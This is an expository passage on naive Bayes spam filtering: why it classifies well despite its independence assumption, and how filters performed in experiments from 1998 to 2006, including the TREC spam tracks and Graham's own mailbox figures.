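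The later filters are only half Bayesian by Robinson's standard. SpamBayes and Bogofilter, another free filter that adopted the new formulas, use Bayesian methods to estimate each word's probability. They then combine the words with a significance test, which comes from a different tradition of statistics and is not naive Bayes. SpamAssassin later added a learning component built on both Graham's and Robinson's work, and its documentation calls the method "Bayesian-like". In everyday use, "Bayesian" came to mean little more than that a filter learns. In *Plan for Spam FAQ*, Graham told people shopping for a filter to ask whether it learned from the mail they received: "If it doesn't learn, it isn't Bayesian." That is sensible advice for a buyer, but it doesn't distinguish Bayesian filters from almost any other trainable classifier.

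## Theory: why a false assumption does limited harm

Because related words tend to appear together, naive Bayes counts some of the evidence more than once, which makes its probabilities wrong, sometimes badly. But a filter only has to decide where to put a message, and it often decides correctly even when the probability is wrong.

### Counting one clue twice

Suppose a mailbox receives equal amounts of spam and ham, and a certain word is four times as common in spam. A message with that word has odds of 4 to 1 of being spam, a probability of 80%. Suppose a second word occurs in exactly the same messages as the first. It adds no information, but naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. This probability is too high, but the message is classified as spam either way because it is more likely to be spam than ham in both calculations.

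Naive Bayes and the correct calculation give different classifications if the message also contains an unrelated word that is nine times as common in ham as in spam. The correct odds of spam are then 4 to 9, a probability of 31%, so the message is probably ham. Naive Bayes gives odds of 16 to 9, or 64%, and classifies it as spam. The results differ only because the evidence for ham is stronger than 4 to 1 but weaker than 16 to 1. If the third word were three times as common in ham, both calculations would favour spam, and if it were twenty times as common, both would favour ham.

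Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, worked out the general version of this example. Let p be the probability of spam given the duplicated word, and q the probability given the unrelated one. The best possible rule chooses spam when q is greater than 1 − p. Naive Bayes chooses spam when q is greater than

(1 − p)² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

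For p = 0.8 the two cut-offs are 0.2 and 0.059, and the ham word above, with q = 0.1, falls between them. On a square plot of all values of p and q, the two rules disagree only in two narrow regions, which together cover about 10% of the area. Each further copy of the word widens these regions, but they never cover more than a quarter of the square, because at worst the classification depends on the duplicated word alone. These areas are not error rates, because real messages are not spread evenly over the square.

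### The right class with the wrong probability

The argument depends on how one measures error. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. Squared error is the squared difference between the estimated and true probabilities. In an example from Domingos and Pazzani, the true probability of a class is 51% and naive Bayes estimates 99%. The squared error is large, but naive Bayes still picks the more likely class, so no classifier with the same information could have a lower expected zero-one loss.

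Their first theorem generalizes this. For a given message, naive Bayes makes the best possible decision exactly when its estimate falls on the same side of 50% as the true probability, no matter how far off the estimate is.

This condition is close to a definition of a correct decision. Domingos and Pazzani also calculated that it holds in half of the space of possible values, whereas the probability estimates are right only along a line through that space. Half is less impressive than it sounds, because estimates with no relation to the truth would also land on the correct side half the time. The theorem shows that naive Bayes can work without independence, but it gives no reason to expect that it will.

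The article's better evidence comes from experiments in which Domingos and Pazzani tried naive Bayes on 28 data sets from a public repository, including medical diagnoses, voting records and types of wine, but not email. It averaged 79.1% accuracy, against 76.2% to 77.6% for three more elaborate programs, and it was more accurate than the best known of them, the decision-tree program C4.5, on 19 of the 28. The attributes in the data were not close to independent, but how strongly pairs of them depended on each other within each class explained at most 4% of the variation in how naive Bayes compared with the other programs.

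### Dependencies that cancel

Overcounting does harm only when it favours the wrong class. If naive Bayes counts every clue in the example twice, including the ham word, the odds of spam become 16 to 81 instead of 4 to 9. The estimate is now too extreme, but the filter still classifies the message as ham, because squaring the odds never moves them past even.

A dependency between words can also cancel out because it is equally strong in spam and ham. Suppose "free" occurs in 40% of spam and 10% of ham, and "offer" in 20% of spam and 5% of ham. Each word multiplies the odds of spam by 4, so naive Bayes multiplies them by 16 for the pair. The correct factor depends on how often the two words occur together in spam and in ham, and it is still 16 if the dependency changes both frequencies by the same proportion.

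| How often the two words occur together | Share of spam with both | Share of ham with both | Correct factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| As often as independence predicts | 8% | 0.5% | 16 |
| Twice as often, in both spam and ham | 16% | 1% | 16 |
| Twice as often in spam, eight times in ham | 16% | 4% | 4 |
| Twice as often in spam, no more often in ham | 16% | 0.5% | 32 |

The words in the second row are dependent, yet naive Bayes gets the factor exactly right. It overstates the evidence for spam in the third row and understates it in the fourth. When a message contains many such pairs, some of these errors offset one another.

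Removing dependencies between attributes does not reliably improve the classifier. Domingos and Pazzani built an artificial problem with six attributes, on which naive Bayes was 92.8% accurate. Merging the two most dependent attributes into one lowered the accuracy to 90.1%, while merging the two least dependent ones raised it to 96.9%. On this problem, the independence assumption did less harm than the classifier's inability to represent rules about particular combinations of attributes, since it can only add up each attribute's separate contribution.

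How often dependencies cancel depends on the email and can't be worked out from the mathematics alone. Overcounting is probably mostly harmless for typical spam, where nearly all the strong clues point the same way. All fifteen tokens in the first spam that Graham analysed pointed the same way. The risk is greater for mixed messages, such as a newsletter the user wants that ends with several lines of standard sales language.

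### How much training mail each method needs

Logistic regression is the natural method to compare with naive Bayes, because it also gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. But it sets all the weights together, to fit the labels of the training mail as well as possible. In the example, it can give the two duplicate words a factor of 2 each instead of 4. Their product is then 4, the final odds are 4 to 9, and the message correctly goes to the inbox.

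In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) argued that naive Bayes can get near its limiting error rate with less training data than logistic regression may need to get near its own. With n features (words, in a spam filter), naive Bayes can do so with a number of examples on the order of log n, while logistic regression may need a number on the order of n. With unlimited data, logistic regression must do at least as well, because it can choose any set of weights, including those of naive Bayes. Many researchers had therefore concluded that logistic regression was nearly always the better choice, without considering how much data each method needs.

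The logarithm appears because naive Bayes estimates each word's frequency separately. With m messages of one kind, the chance that an estimated frequency is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²m). A vocabulary of n words requires 2n estimates, one in spam and one in ham for each word, so the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most 4n × e^(−2ε²m). For 95% confidence that every estimate is within 5 percentage points of the true frequency, a filter with 1,000 words needs about 2,260 messages of each kind. With a million words, it needs about 3,640, or roughly 60% more.

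Accurate frequencies do not guarantee accurate decisions, so Ng and Jordan needed further conditions:

- Spam and ham must each make up at least some fixed share of the mail.
- No word may be too rare or too common in either class.
- Few messages may score close to the borderline, where small errors in the weights would change the verdict. This holds if a fixed fraction of the words carry information about the class and the words are independent, or at least not too strongly dependent.

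Email fits these conditions poorly. Most words are rare, and an error of 5 percentage points hardly matters for a word found in 40% of spam but makes the estimate useless for a word found in 0.5%. A large share of the vocabulary is also neutral. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect naive Bayes to learn quickly from email, but doesn't guarantee it.

Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 data sets, none of them email, averaging the results of 1,000 random splits of each into training and test data. Naive Bayes generally did better with few training examples, and with more, logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it. The exceptions were mainly small data sets, which may have had too few examples for logistic regression to catch up.

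Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, repeated these experiments and judged that the two regimes "may not be so reliable". They found the pattern in only three of the seven data sets with discrete features, the kind most like the presence or absence of words. But they left out training sets with fewer examples than variables, because their version of logistic regression could not estimate all its weights from so little data. Naive Bayes should have its largest advantage on such sets, and a spam filter normally has far more words than messages.

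The original proof also had a gap. It dealt with a version of logistic regression that directly minimises the number of training errors, which is hard to compute, while practical programs minimise a smoother measure called the logistic loss. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) analysed the practical version and found that it too needs at least on the order of n examples. The usual advice has changed little, and *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) still expects naive Bayes to do better only when samples are small.

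This favours naive Bayes for one user's mailbox. A new user may have a few hundred sorted messages, and even Graham had only about 8,000, while his 2003 filter contained 187,000 tokens. A provider with millions of messages should do better with logistic regression, which Hotmail adopted.

The point at which one method overtakes the other is much harder to determine. Kołcz and Yih (2007), in *Raising the Baseline for High-Precision Text Classifiers*, compared the two on Hotmail messages and two collections from the TREC evaluations. They measured the average share of spam caught across false positive rates from 0 to 10%.

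| Collection | Training messages | Distinct words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotmail | 765,000 | 2,644,921 | 25% | 49% |
| TREC 2005 | 30,727 | 208,844 | 82% | 95% |
| TREC 2006 | 12,607 | 133,495 | 80% | 94% |

All three collections contained more distinct words than messages, even Hotmail's, because larger collections also contain more distinct words. Logistic regression still outperformed naive Bayes on all three, including the one with about ten distinct words for every message. One likely reason is that Kołcz and Yih penalised large weights, which reduces the amount of data logistic regression needs. Ng and Jordan's analysis did not include such penalties. If these results carry over to personal mail, logistic regression may overtake naive Bayes below 12,000 messages, much sooner than comparing the numbers of distinct words and messages would suggest.

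### Why a crude method can learn faster

Bias and variance describe the same trade-off. Bias is the error that would remain with unlimited training data, and variance is the additional error from training on a limited, partly random sample. Naive Bayes tends to have high bias because its assumption is false, and low variance because each weight depends on only a few counts.

Suppose two words occur together in 200 training messages and separately in only three. Logistic regression without a penalty relies on those three messages to divide the weight between the words, and three different messages might have reversed the split. Naive Bayes overcounts the pair, but it gives both words nearly the same weight whatever the three messages contain.

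Consistent scores can matter more for classification than accurate ones, because an exaggerated score usually stays on the correct side of the borderline, while random fluctuation can push a score across it. Domingos and Pazzani demonstrated this with artificial problems that suited C4.5 much better than naive Bayes. C4.5 eventually reached 100% accuracy on them, while naive Bayes could never exceed 65–70%. But naive Bayes was more accurate with up to about 1,000 examples, and its lead lasted longer when there were more attributes.

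By 2001 the success of naive Bayes was so well known that Hand and Yu called it folklore in *Idiot's Bayes*. They reviewed the results on real data and the theoretical explanations for them.

No one in 2002 could have predicted from these explanations how well naive Bayes would filter spam. That depends on how often overcounted words outweigh the rest of the evidence in real messages, which one can learn only by testing a filter on mail. The theorems also leave out changes in spam over time. These changes might even help naive Bayes a little, because if only recent messages are a good guide, the useful training set stays small however long the user has been collecting mail.

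### Scores that overstate certainty

The result about zero-one loss applies when both kinds of error are equally bad. If a false positive is as bad as nine missed spams, a filter should block a message only when the odds of spam exceed 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If a false positive is as bad as 999 missed spams, the threshold rises to 99.9%.

The error in the first double-counting example matters more when the threshold is high. The correct probability was 80%, but naive Bayes gave 94%. Both are above 50%, so a filter with that threshold would block the message either way. At Graham's threshold of 90%, naive Bayes blocks a message that it should have delivered.

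More redundant words can push ham past a stricter threshold. Suppose five words always occur together, and each is four times as common in spam as in ham. Naive Bayes puts the odds of spam at 1,024 to 1, or just over 99.9%. The correct probability is still 80%, so one in five of these messages is ham, rather than the roughly one in a thousand that the score implies. Setting the threshold at 99.9% therefore doesn't limit the risk to 0.1%, and a user can't determine the actual risk from the score alone.

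Kołcz and Yih attribute the poor performance of naive Bayes at low false positive rates to this overconfidence. The overconfidence is particularly common in long messages, which can contain more related words.

In practice, a filter's designer can ignore the stated probability and set the threshold by experiment, raising it until the filter makes few enough mistakes on sorted mail that it has not trained on. Adjusting the threshold can also correct other faults. Domingos and Pazzani considered a category that includes every example with at least 8 of 25 features. Naive Bayes wrongly includes examples with 6 or 7, even after training on every possible combination. Adding a constant to the score, which is equivalent to moving the threshold, removed all such errors in their preliminary tests on similar problems with fewer than 18 features.

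Moving the threshold works less well when naive Bayes overrates some messages more than others. The message with five duplicate words has correct odds of 4 to 1, but naive Bayes puts them at 1,024 to 1. A message with three independent words, each four times as common in spam, has correct odds of 64 to 1, which naive Bayes gets right. The second message is much more likely to be spam, but naive Bayes ranks it lower, so no threshold will block it without also blocking the first. Such cases are why Zhang, Jiang and Su, in *Augmenting Naive Bayes for Ranking*, were concerned about poor probability estimates even though naive Bayes classifies well.

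Fisher combining, which treats independence as a hypothesis to reject, is one response to the problem. Kołcz and Yih tried a simpler one, averaging the logarithms of the words' odds instead of adding them. The score can then never exceed that of the strongest single word. In the example, the five duplicates score 4 to 1, which is correct, but so do the three independent words, whose combined evidence is stronger. Even so, averaging raised the share of spam caught, on the same measure as before, from 25% to 51% on the Hotmail collection, from 82% to 89% on TREC 2005 and from 80% to 87% on TREC 2006. On Hotmail's mail it did slightly better than logistic regression, perhaps because users had mislabelled 2–5% of the messages and logistic regression had fitted some of their mistakes.

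## Controlled tests on fixed collections of mail

Researchers can measure how often naive Bayes misjudges real messages by training a filter on part of a collection of mail that people have already sorted and counting its errors on the rest. They began doing this in 1998 with a few hundred test messages, and by 2005 they were using more than 300,000.

### The first tests, in 1998

Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, used the version of naive Bayes that records only whether each word is present. Of their 1,789 messages, 88% were spam. They trained the filter on the first 1,538 and tested it on the 251 that arrived later. They dropped words that occurred fewer than three times, kept the 500 features that best separated spam from legitimate mail, and blocked a message only if its spam probability exceeded 99.9%.

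The filter first used only words, then also about 35 phrases, such as "FREE!" and "be over 21", and finally about 20 other features, most of them from a short brainstorming meeting. These features included the sender's type of domain (spam almost never came from .edu addresses), whether the message had an attachment, the hour it arrived and the share of symbols in the subject line. The published percentages fit a test set of 175 spam and 76 ham messages, which gives the following counts.

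| Features | Spam caught, of 175 | Ham lost, of 76 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 165 | 5 | 94.3% | 97.1% |
| Words and phrases | 165 | 4 | 94.3% | 97.6% |
| Words, phrases and other features | 172 | 0 | 98.3% | 100% |

The word-only filter blocked 5 of 76 ham messages, or 6.6%. Its precision was still 97.1% because most of the test messages were spam. The result also shows how overconfident naive Bayes can be. If its probabilities had been right, fewer than one in a thousand blocked messages would have been ham, but 5 in 170 were. Sahami and colleagues did not trust the probabilities, but they considered the threshold reasonable after looking at the scores.

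The perfect precision in the last row was measured on only 76 ham messages. A filter that misclassifies 3.9% of ham in the long run would still have a 5% chance of getting all 76 right. The ham also came from folders of saved mail, so it left out mail that people had read once and deleted, such as newsletters and notices, which a filter must also let through.

Sahami and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a more realistic test. They trained the full filter on 2,593 messages from one user's previous year of mail, then tested it on all 222 messages the user received the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 spams, or 80%, and wrongly marked 3 of the 177 ham messages as spam. One of these was a spam that somebody had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam...", and the other two were news stories about hype in the web search industry. Since the user would not have missed any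 of them, Sahami and colleagues judged the filter practical for commercial use. That conclusion was generous, because the test covered only one week of one person's mail and the filter let through one spam in five.

In another experiment, they divided spam into pornographic and other spam, expecting the filter to describe each kind better. Recall fell from 94.2% to 77.0%, even though they did not count confusing the two kinds of spam as an error. They thought this was mainly because each category had less training mail, which made its word frequencies less reliable. This problem, called variance, affects crude methods less, which is why they can compete with more complex ones when data are scarce.

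A second naive Bayes filter, by Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin, also appeared in 1998. It caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives after training on 160 spam and 466 legitimate messages. Graham later cited the small training set as one reason it did worse than his own filter.

### Keyword rules and the price of a lost message

Neither of these results helps much in deciding whether users should have switched from the filters they already had. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) compared naive Bayes with the 58 keyword patterns Microsoft supplied with its email program Outlook 2000. One pattern matched messages whose text contained ",000", "!!" and "$".

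The test mail was Androutsopoulos's own, made up of 481 spams received over 22 months and 618 ham messages saved over 36 months. To make the task harder, the researchers kept only the first five messages from each correspondent, reasoning that a user would by then have added the person to an address book, so the filter could let later messages through. They used tenfold cross-validation, dividing the mail at random into ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine.

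They scored the filters by the weighted total of errors, using the weights Mason later recommended (1, 9 and 999). They set the naive Bayes threshold to 50%, 90% or 99.9% to match. Outlook's patterns have no threshold, so they always caught 255 spams and lost 13 ham messages. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages for the simplest version of the naive Bayes filter.

| Weight of a false positive | Spam caught by naive Bayes, of 481 | Ham lost by naive Bayes, of 618 | Total for naive Bayes | Total for Outlook's patterns | Total with no filter |
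|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 404 | 21 | 98 | 239 | 481 |
| 9 | 379 | 13 | 219 | 343 | 481 |
| 999 | 226 | 3 | 3,252 | 13,213 | 481 |

The middle row gives the most direct comparison, because both filters misclassified 13 ham messages as spam. Naive Bayes caught 379 spams, and the keyword patterns caught 255. Naive Bayes also beat the patterns after very little training, in a series of tests that started with about 100 messages. But at a weight of 999, meant for a filter that deletes what it blocks, misclassifying even three ham messages makes naive Bayes much worse than no filter.

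A companion study, *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* by Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, mixed the same 481 spams with 2,412 messages from a mailing list for linguists. At the weight of 999, the filter was better than no filter only when it used exactly 300 words, the only setting at which it lost no ham. The researchers pointed out that nobody could expect to choose the right number in advance, and concluded that the filter was not safe enough to delete mail on its own. They suggested returning blocked messages to the sender with a request to write again to a private address, and a riddle to keep out automatic replies.

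Naive Bayes was clearly worth using in both studies at weights of 1 and 9, which suit filters that do not delete mail. The exact margins are less certain because the researchers reported results for whichever vocabulary size had worked best in each setting. They also removed HTML and used no header fields except the subject line, so the filter lacked clues that Graham's program later used.

The advantage over keyword rules did not depend on Bayes' rule. In *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues also tried a memory-based classifier on the linguists' mail, which stores all the training messages and gives a new message the class of the stored ones most similar to it. With both errors weighted equally, this classifier caught 85% of spam at 96% precision, while naive Bayes caught 82% at 99%. The two methods, which both learned from sorted mail, had almost the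 same weighted totals, and both did far better than Outlook's patterns.

### Keeping the messages in order

Randomly dividing the mail makes good use of a small collection, but it means a filter can train on messages that arrived after the ones it is tested on. If a spammer sends the same advertisement for a month, some copies will probably end up in the training mail and others in the test mail. Cormack points out that cross-validation assumes spam does not change over time, although this does not make its results worthless.

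Later tests kept the messages in order. In *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*, Metsis, Androutsopoulos and Paliouras (2006) compared five versions of naive Bayes on six collections, each combining the ham of particular employees of the energy company Enron with recent spam. They kept the spam and the ham each in their original order, varied the proportion of spam as in a real mailbox, and retrained the filters as the mail came in. They also compared the versions at every threshold, so that none would score better merely because its default threshold suited the test.

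More elaborate descendants of naive Bayes did not necessarily do better. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayes Variants in Content-Based Learning for Spam Filtering*, Seewald compared SpamBayes with two extended systems, SA-Train and CRM114, on about 65,000 messages from seven users and 25,000 that one user received over 18 weeks. The three performed very similarly, but the extended systems had weaknesses that SpamBayes did not, and SpamBayes deteriorated least over time. Seewald therefore recommended SpamBayes, the simplest of the three. SpamBayes merges its word probabilities by Fisher combining, so the result supports simple word counting more than strict naive Bayes.

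Cormack and Lynam, in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, ran eleven versions of six free filters on all 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004. The filters processed the messages in order and received corrections as they went. The researchers concluded that content filters could remove 98% of spam while losing 0.1% of legitimate mail, far better than the results of 1998 and 2000. But the test used only one person's mail, and four fifths of it was spam.

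### The TREC evaluation of 2005

By this time the makers of many filters were advertising accuracies that nobody could compare, because each maker had tested its own filter on its own mail. *Overview of the TREC 2005 Spam Track* (Cormack and Lynam, 2005) listed the alternatives to a standard test as testimonials, uncontrolled experiments and "warm, fuzzy feelings". TREC's new spam track tested 53 filters. Twelve groups submitted 44 of them, and the organisers added nine versions of popular free programs, which they set up in consultation with the programs' authors.

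Four of the track's eight collections were complete, and the other four were subsets of the public one with some of the spam or ham left out. The owners of the private collections ran the filters themselves, so nobody had to publish personal mail.

| Collection | Ham | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| Public (Enron mail with added spam) | 39,399 | 52,790 |
| Mr. X (private) | 9,038 | 40,048 |
| S. B. (private) | 6,231 | 775 |
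| T. M. (private) | 150,685 | 19,516 |

*TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack and Lynam, 2005) describes a test in which the filter starts without any sorted mail. The filter marks each message as spam or ham and gives it a score, then learns the correct answer before it receives the next message, as if a very diligent user were correcting it. It may not look anything up on the internet, which rules out live blocklists. The filters learned quickly, and early mistakes made up little of their total error.

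The public collection was partly artificial. A US energy regulator had released Enron's email during an investigation, and about 43,000 of the messages still had reasonably complete headers. Only about 5% of them were spam, so the organisers added some 50,000 spams from 2005 and changed their dates, addresses and names to make it look as if Enron's staff had received them in 2001 and 2002. A filter might have learned to recognise these changes instead of the spam, so the organisers trained two filters on the mixture, searched the filters' word lists for signs of the changes and removed the few they found, such as times that ignored daylight saving.

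They still expected the public collection to produce odd results, but its results were no further from the private collections' results than those were from one another. This is only partly reassuring, because results varied widely among the private collections.

Mr. X had used SpamAssassin and reported the errors he noticed, but his original labels still counted 421 spams as ham. With these labels, a filter that caught those spams would have appeared to be losing legitimate mail, and the measured false positive rates of the best filters would have been more than ten times too high. The organisers therefore ran several filters over each collection and had a person recheck every message on which a filter and the label disagreed. This process could miss a wrong label only if every filter made the same mistake.

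### Measuring errors without choosing a threshold

Two filters are hard to compare if one loses less ham and the other misses less spam, since either could improve on one count by moving its threshold. TREC also measured how well each filter's scores ranked the messages. Plotting the share of spam caught against the share of ham lost at every possible threshold gives a curve. The closer the area under it is to 100%, the better the ranking. TREC reported the shortfall from 100%, or area error.

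The area error is also the chance that a randomly chosen ham message scores higher than a randomly chosen spam. Suppose two ham messages score 0.1 and 0.6, and three spams score 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Of the six possible pairs of one ham and one spam, only one is in the wrong order, the ham at 0.6 and the spam at 0.5, so the area error is 1/6, or about 17%. Good spam filters have area errors well below 1%.

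The area covers thresholds nobody would use, including ones that lose half of all ham. TREC therefore also reported how much spam each filter missed at the threshold where it lost 0.1% of ham. The table gives the results of six filters on the public collection.

| Filter | Ham lost at the filter's own threshold | Spam missed at that threshold | Area error | Spam missed if 0.1% of ham is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
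| Compression model | 0.23% | 0.95% | 0.019% | 1.78% |
| Bogofilter | 0.01% | 10.47% | 0.048% | 3.41% |
| SpamAssassin, Bayes component only | 0.25% | 1.29% | 0.059% | 2.56% |
| SpamProbe | 0.15% | 2.11% | 0.059% | 2.77% |
| SpamBayes | 0.26% | 4.10% | 0.164% | 6.92% |
| POPFile | 0.92% | 1.26% | 0.325% | 7.35% |

None of the six showed the dramatic failures that sceptics had predicted. Bogofilter ranked about one pair in 2,100 wrongly. At its own cautious threshold, it lost only about 4 of the 39,399 ham messages but let through a tenth of the spam. When thresholds were set to lose 0.1% of ham, every filter in the table caught more than 92% of spam.

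On this collection, SpamAssassin's Bayes component also did better alone than as part of the complete program. The complete program, run with its standard settings and without the network checks that TREC excluded, had an area error of 0.516%, nearly nine times that of the Bayes component. But on Mr. X's mail, the two were about equal.

The filters' accuracy depended heavily on whose mail they sorted. The next table shows their area errors on the private collections. It has no result for POPFile on the largest collection.

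| Filter | Mr. X | S. B. | T. M. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression model | 0.069% | 0.285% | 0.135% |
| Bogofilter | 0.045% | 1.426% | 0.792% |
| SpamAssassin, Bayes component only | 0.097% | 1.620% | 0.736% |
| SpamProbe | 0.097% | 2.039% | 0.445% |
| SpamBayes | 0.138% | 1.892% | 0.294% |
| POPFile | 0.326% | 2.199% | – |

With the same settings, Bogofilter missed 6.5% of Mr. X's spam and 73% of S. B.'s. One likely reason is that S. B. received only 775 spams, compared with Mr. X's 40,000, so the filter had few examples to learn from. Someone who tried Bogofilter on only one mailbox could have concluded that it worked very well or that it hardly worked, depending on the mailbox.

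Cormack and Lynam also recorded what kinds of ham the filters lost from S. B.'s mail. SpamBayes lost 9 of 6,231 messages: four automated notices, three mailing-list messages, one commercial message and one personal letter. Nearly half of S. B.'s ham came from four mailing lists, which should be easy for a filter to recognise, so the low loss rate may not hold for mailboxes full of letters from strangers.

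The organisers concluded that content filters "can be quite effective, but not a panacea". *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) reports that the common free filters performed well, but neither as well nor as badly as others had reported.

### How a compression filter works

The best filter on the public collection used a method for compressing files instead of counting words. Andrej Bratko and Bogdan Filipič of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia had adapted the method to filter spam. It saves space by predicting the next character of a text and giving shorter codes to more likely characters. A character with a predicted probability of 1/2 takes one bit, one with a probability of 1/16 takes four, and in general a character with probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

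The filter builds one predictive model from spam and another from ham. Each model records which characters followed each short string in its training mail. It predicts each character from those just before it, using longer strings if they appeared in its training mail and shorter ones if they did not. The filter then calculates how many bits each model would need to encode a new message. If the spam model needs fewer, the message resembles earlier spam more than earlier ham.

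This method is closely related to naive Bayes. If the spam model encodes a message in 20 fewer bits than the ham model, it gives the message a probability 2²⁰ times as high, which multiplies the odds of spam by about a million. But naive Bayes assumes independence, whereas the compression model predicts each character from those before it. After "unsubscrib", both models give "e" a probability close to 1, so the letter adds almost nothing to either bit count and barely changes the odds. The same happens, to a lesser extent, with stock phrases of several words, but the model cannot account for connections between distant parts of a message.

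Cormack called the success of compression the most startling result of the evaluation, but the track compared complete programs, so it could not isolate the cause. One plausible reason is less double-counting. Another is that a compression filter does not need to split the text into words. A word-counting filter that has learned "inkjet" has no data on "i-n-k-j-e-t" and, depending on its rules, may split it into six single letters. A compression model stores the sequence as written and will still match parts of it if the spammer changes the rest. It also learns patterns in punctuation, HTML and header layout without hand-made features.

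The advantage was substantial but did not hold on every collection. The compression model had the lowest area error in the table on three of the four complete collections, but Bogofilter did better on Mr. X's mail, with 0.045% against the compression model's 0.069%. When both filters misclassified 0.1% of his ham, Bogofilter missed 3.9% of the spam and the compression model missed 9.7%.

### Whether POPFile's result counts against textbook naive Bayes

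Several of the leading "Bayesian" filters, including Bogofilter and SpamBayes, use Fisher combining and so are not strictly naive Bayes. POPFile, written by the programmer John Graham-Cumming, was much closer to the textbook calculation. It had the highest area error of the six filters on the public collection, nearly seven times that of Bogofilter. The textbook method is one possible explanation.

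Some of the evidence fits the overconfidence that Kołcz and Yih described. On Mr. X's mail, POPFile lost 0.96% of ham and missed only 0.49% of spam at its own threshold. But at a threshold strict enough to lose just 0.1% of ham, it missed 87% of the spam. Some ham must therefore have scored higher than most of the spam, which is what overconfidence would produce.

However, 0.1% of Mr. X's ham is only nine messages, so a few unusual messages could account for the collapse. On S. B.'s mail, at the same rate of ham loss, POPFile missed 25% of the spam, less than Bogofilter (31%) or SpamBayes (41%), though that result depends on about six messages.

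SpamBayes and Bogofilter both used Fisher combining, yet on the public collection SpamBayes had 3.4 times the area error of Bogofilter. POPFile, which did not use it, had only twice the area error of SpamBayes. Choices other than the combining formula therefore made at least as much difference. The programs also differed in how they divided messages into tokens, how they treated rare words and when they trained. The TREC scores are thus compatible with a weakness in textbook naive Bayes but cannot establish one. Measuring the effect of the formula would require changing it within a single program and leaving everything else alone, as the SpamBayes developers did on their own mail.

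The evaluation also provides little evidence of how naive Bayes compared with the best alternatives of the time. Apart from naive Bayes and its derivatives, standard machine learning methods were, in Cormack's words, "conspicuously absent" in 2005.

### Slower corrections and newer spam

The next round filled some of that gap and was a harder test. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) reports how filters from nine groups sorted a new English collection of 37,822 messages, a Chinese one of 64,620, and more recent mail from Mr. X and S. B. The three best were the compression filter, a classifier from Tufts University that sets its weights jointly, and OSBF-Lua, a free filter by Fidelis Assis, who had worked on CRM114. Cormack thought OSBF-Lua was slightly better than the other two, but the data could not confirm this.

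In a new version of the test, a filter received the correct label of a message only after it had classified about 1,000 more. On the English collection, this delay raised the area error of OSBF-Lua from 0.054% to 0.167%, of the compression filter from 0.061% to 0.246%, and of Tony Meyer's entry from 0.233% to 0.413%. Real users are slower than the ideal user assumed in the basic test and miss some errors altogether, so the 2005 figures probably overstate how well the filters would work in ordinary use.

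People also give filters wrong corrections. Cormack describes a website where Graham-Cumming collected 357,380 judgments from volunteers on 92,186 messages. On average, the volunteers disagreed with the official label about 6.75% of the time, several times the error rates of the better filters. Mailbox owners might judge more accurately, because they know the senders and may take more care, but a filter that learns from their corrections will still learn some of their mistakes.

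On the other hand, TREC tested filters without the blocklists and reports from other users that often supplemented them in practice. These can catch spam whose wording looks innocent. Even so, after the third round, in 2007, Cormack considered area errors of about 0.1% or less typical of spam filters.

All these tests replayed old mail, so the spammers who wrote it could not react to the filter being tested. The mail of 2005 and 2006 does contain some reaction to filters in general, since spammers had by then had three years to adapt to the programs that followed Graham's essay. Cormack found the newer collections no harder than the older ones and concluded that spammers had not defeated content filters. On Mr. X's mail, for example, Meyer's best entry had an area error of 0.138% in the 2005 round (messages from 2003 and 2004) and 0.133% in the 2006 round (messages from late 2005 and early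 2006), although the volume of spam had grown by about half. The filters kept learning during the tests, so these results apply only to a filter whose user keeps correcting it.

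## Reports from filters in daily use

In daily use, unlike in a TREC test, spammers can react to a filter, and its users forget to correct it or disagree about what spam is. Reports from people who ran such filters cover these conditions, but they are less reliable than the controlled tests. The people reporting had chosen the filter and sometimes written it, they counted its errors themselves, and they rarely had a comparable group of users without it.

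### One programmer's mailbox

In August 2002 Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and had produced no false positives. He estimated a false positive rate below 0.03% from about 4,000 legitimate messages. But a filter that misclassifies 0.075% of legitimate mail on average, about one message in 1,300, still has a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 4,000 messages. His training collection also held about 4,000 legitimate messages, so the count may include mail the filter had been trained on.

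The later figures for missed spam are consistent with the first. In *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (Graham, 2002), written that December, Graham reported receiving about 45 spams a day and finding about one a week in his inbox, or roughly 1 in 315. Between 10 December and 10 January, he received about 1,750 spams, and 4 got past the filter. In *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003), a year after the original essay, he reported that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

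Graham's filter missed only four spams, so its long-run miss rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.06% to 0.6%. That range is too wide to confirm his belief that it caught slightly less spam than CRM114, which caught 99.8%.

Two of the four missed spams happened to use words common in his legitimate mail. The third was sent through a badly secured web form, which gave it headers that looked legitimate, and it scored 0.88, just under the threshold of 0.9. The last contained a few neutral words and a link that was presented as somebody's new homepage but led to an advertisement for a pornographic site.

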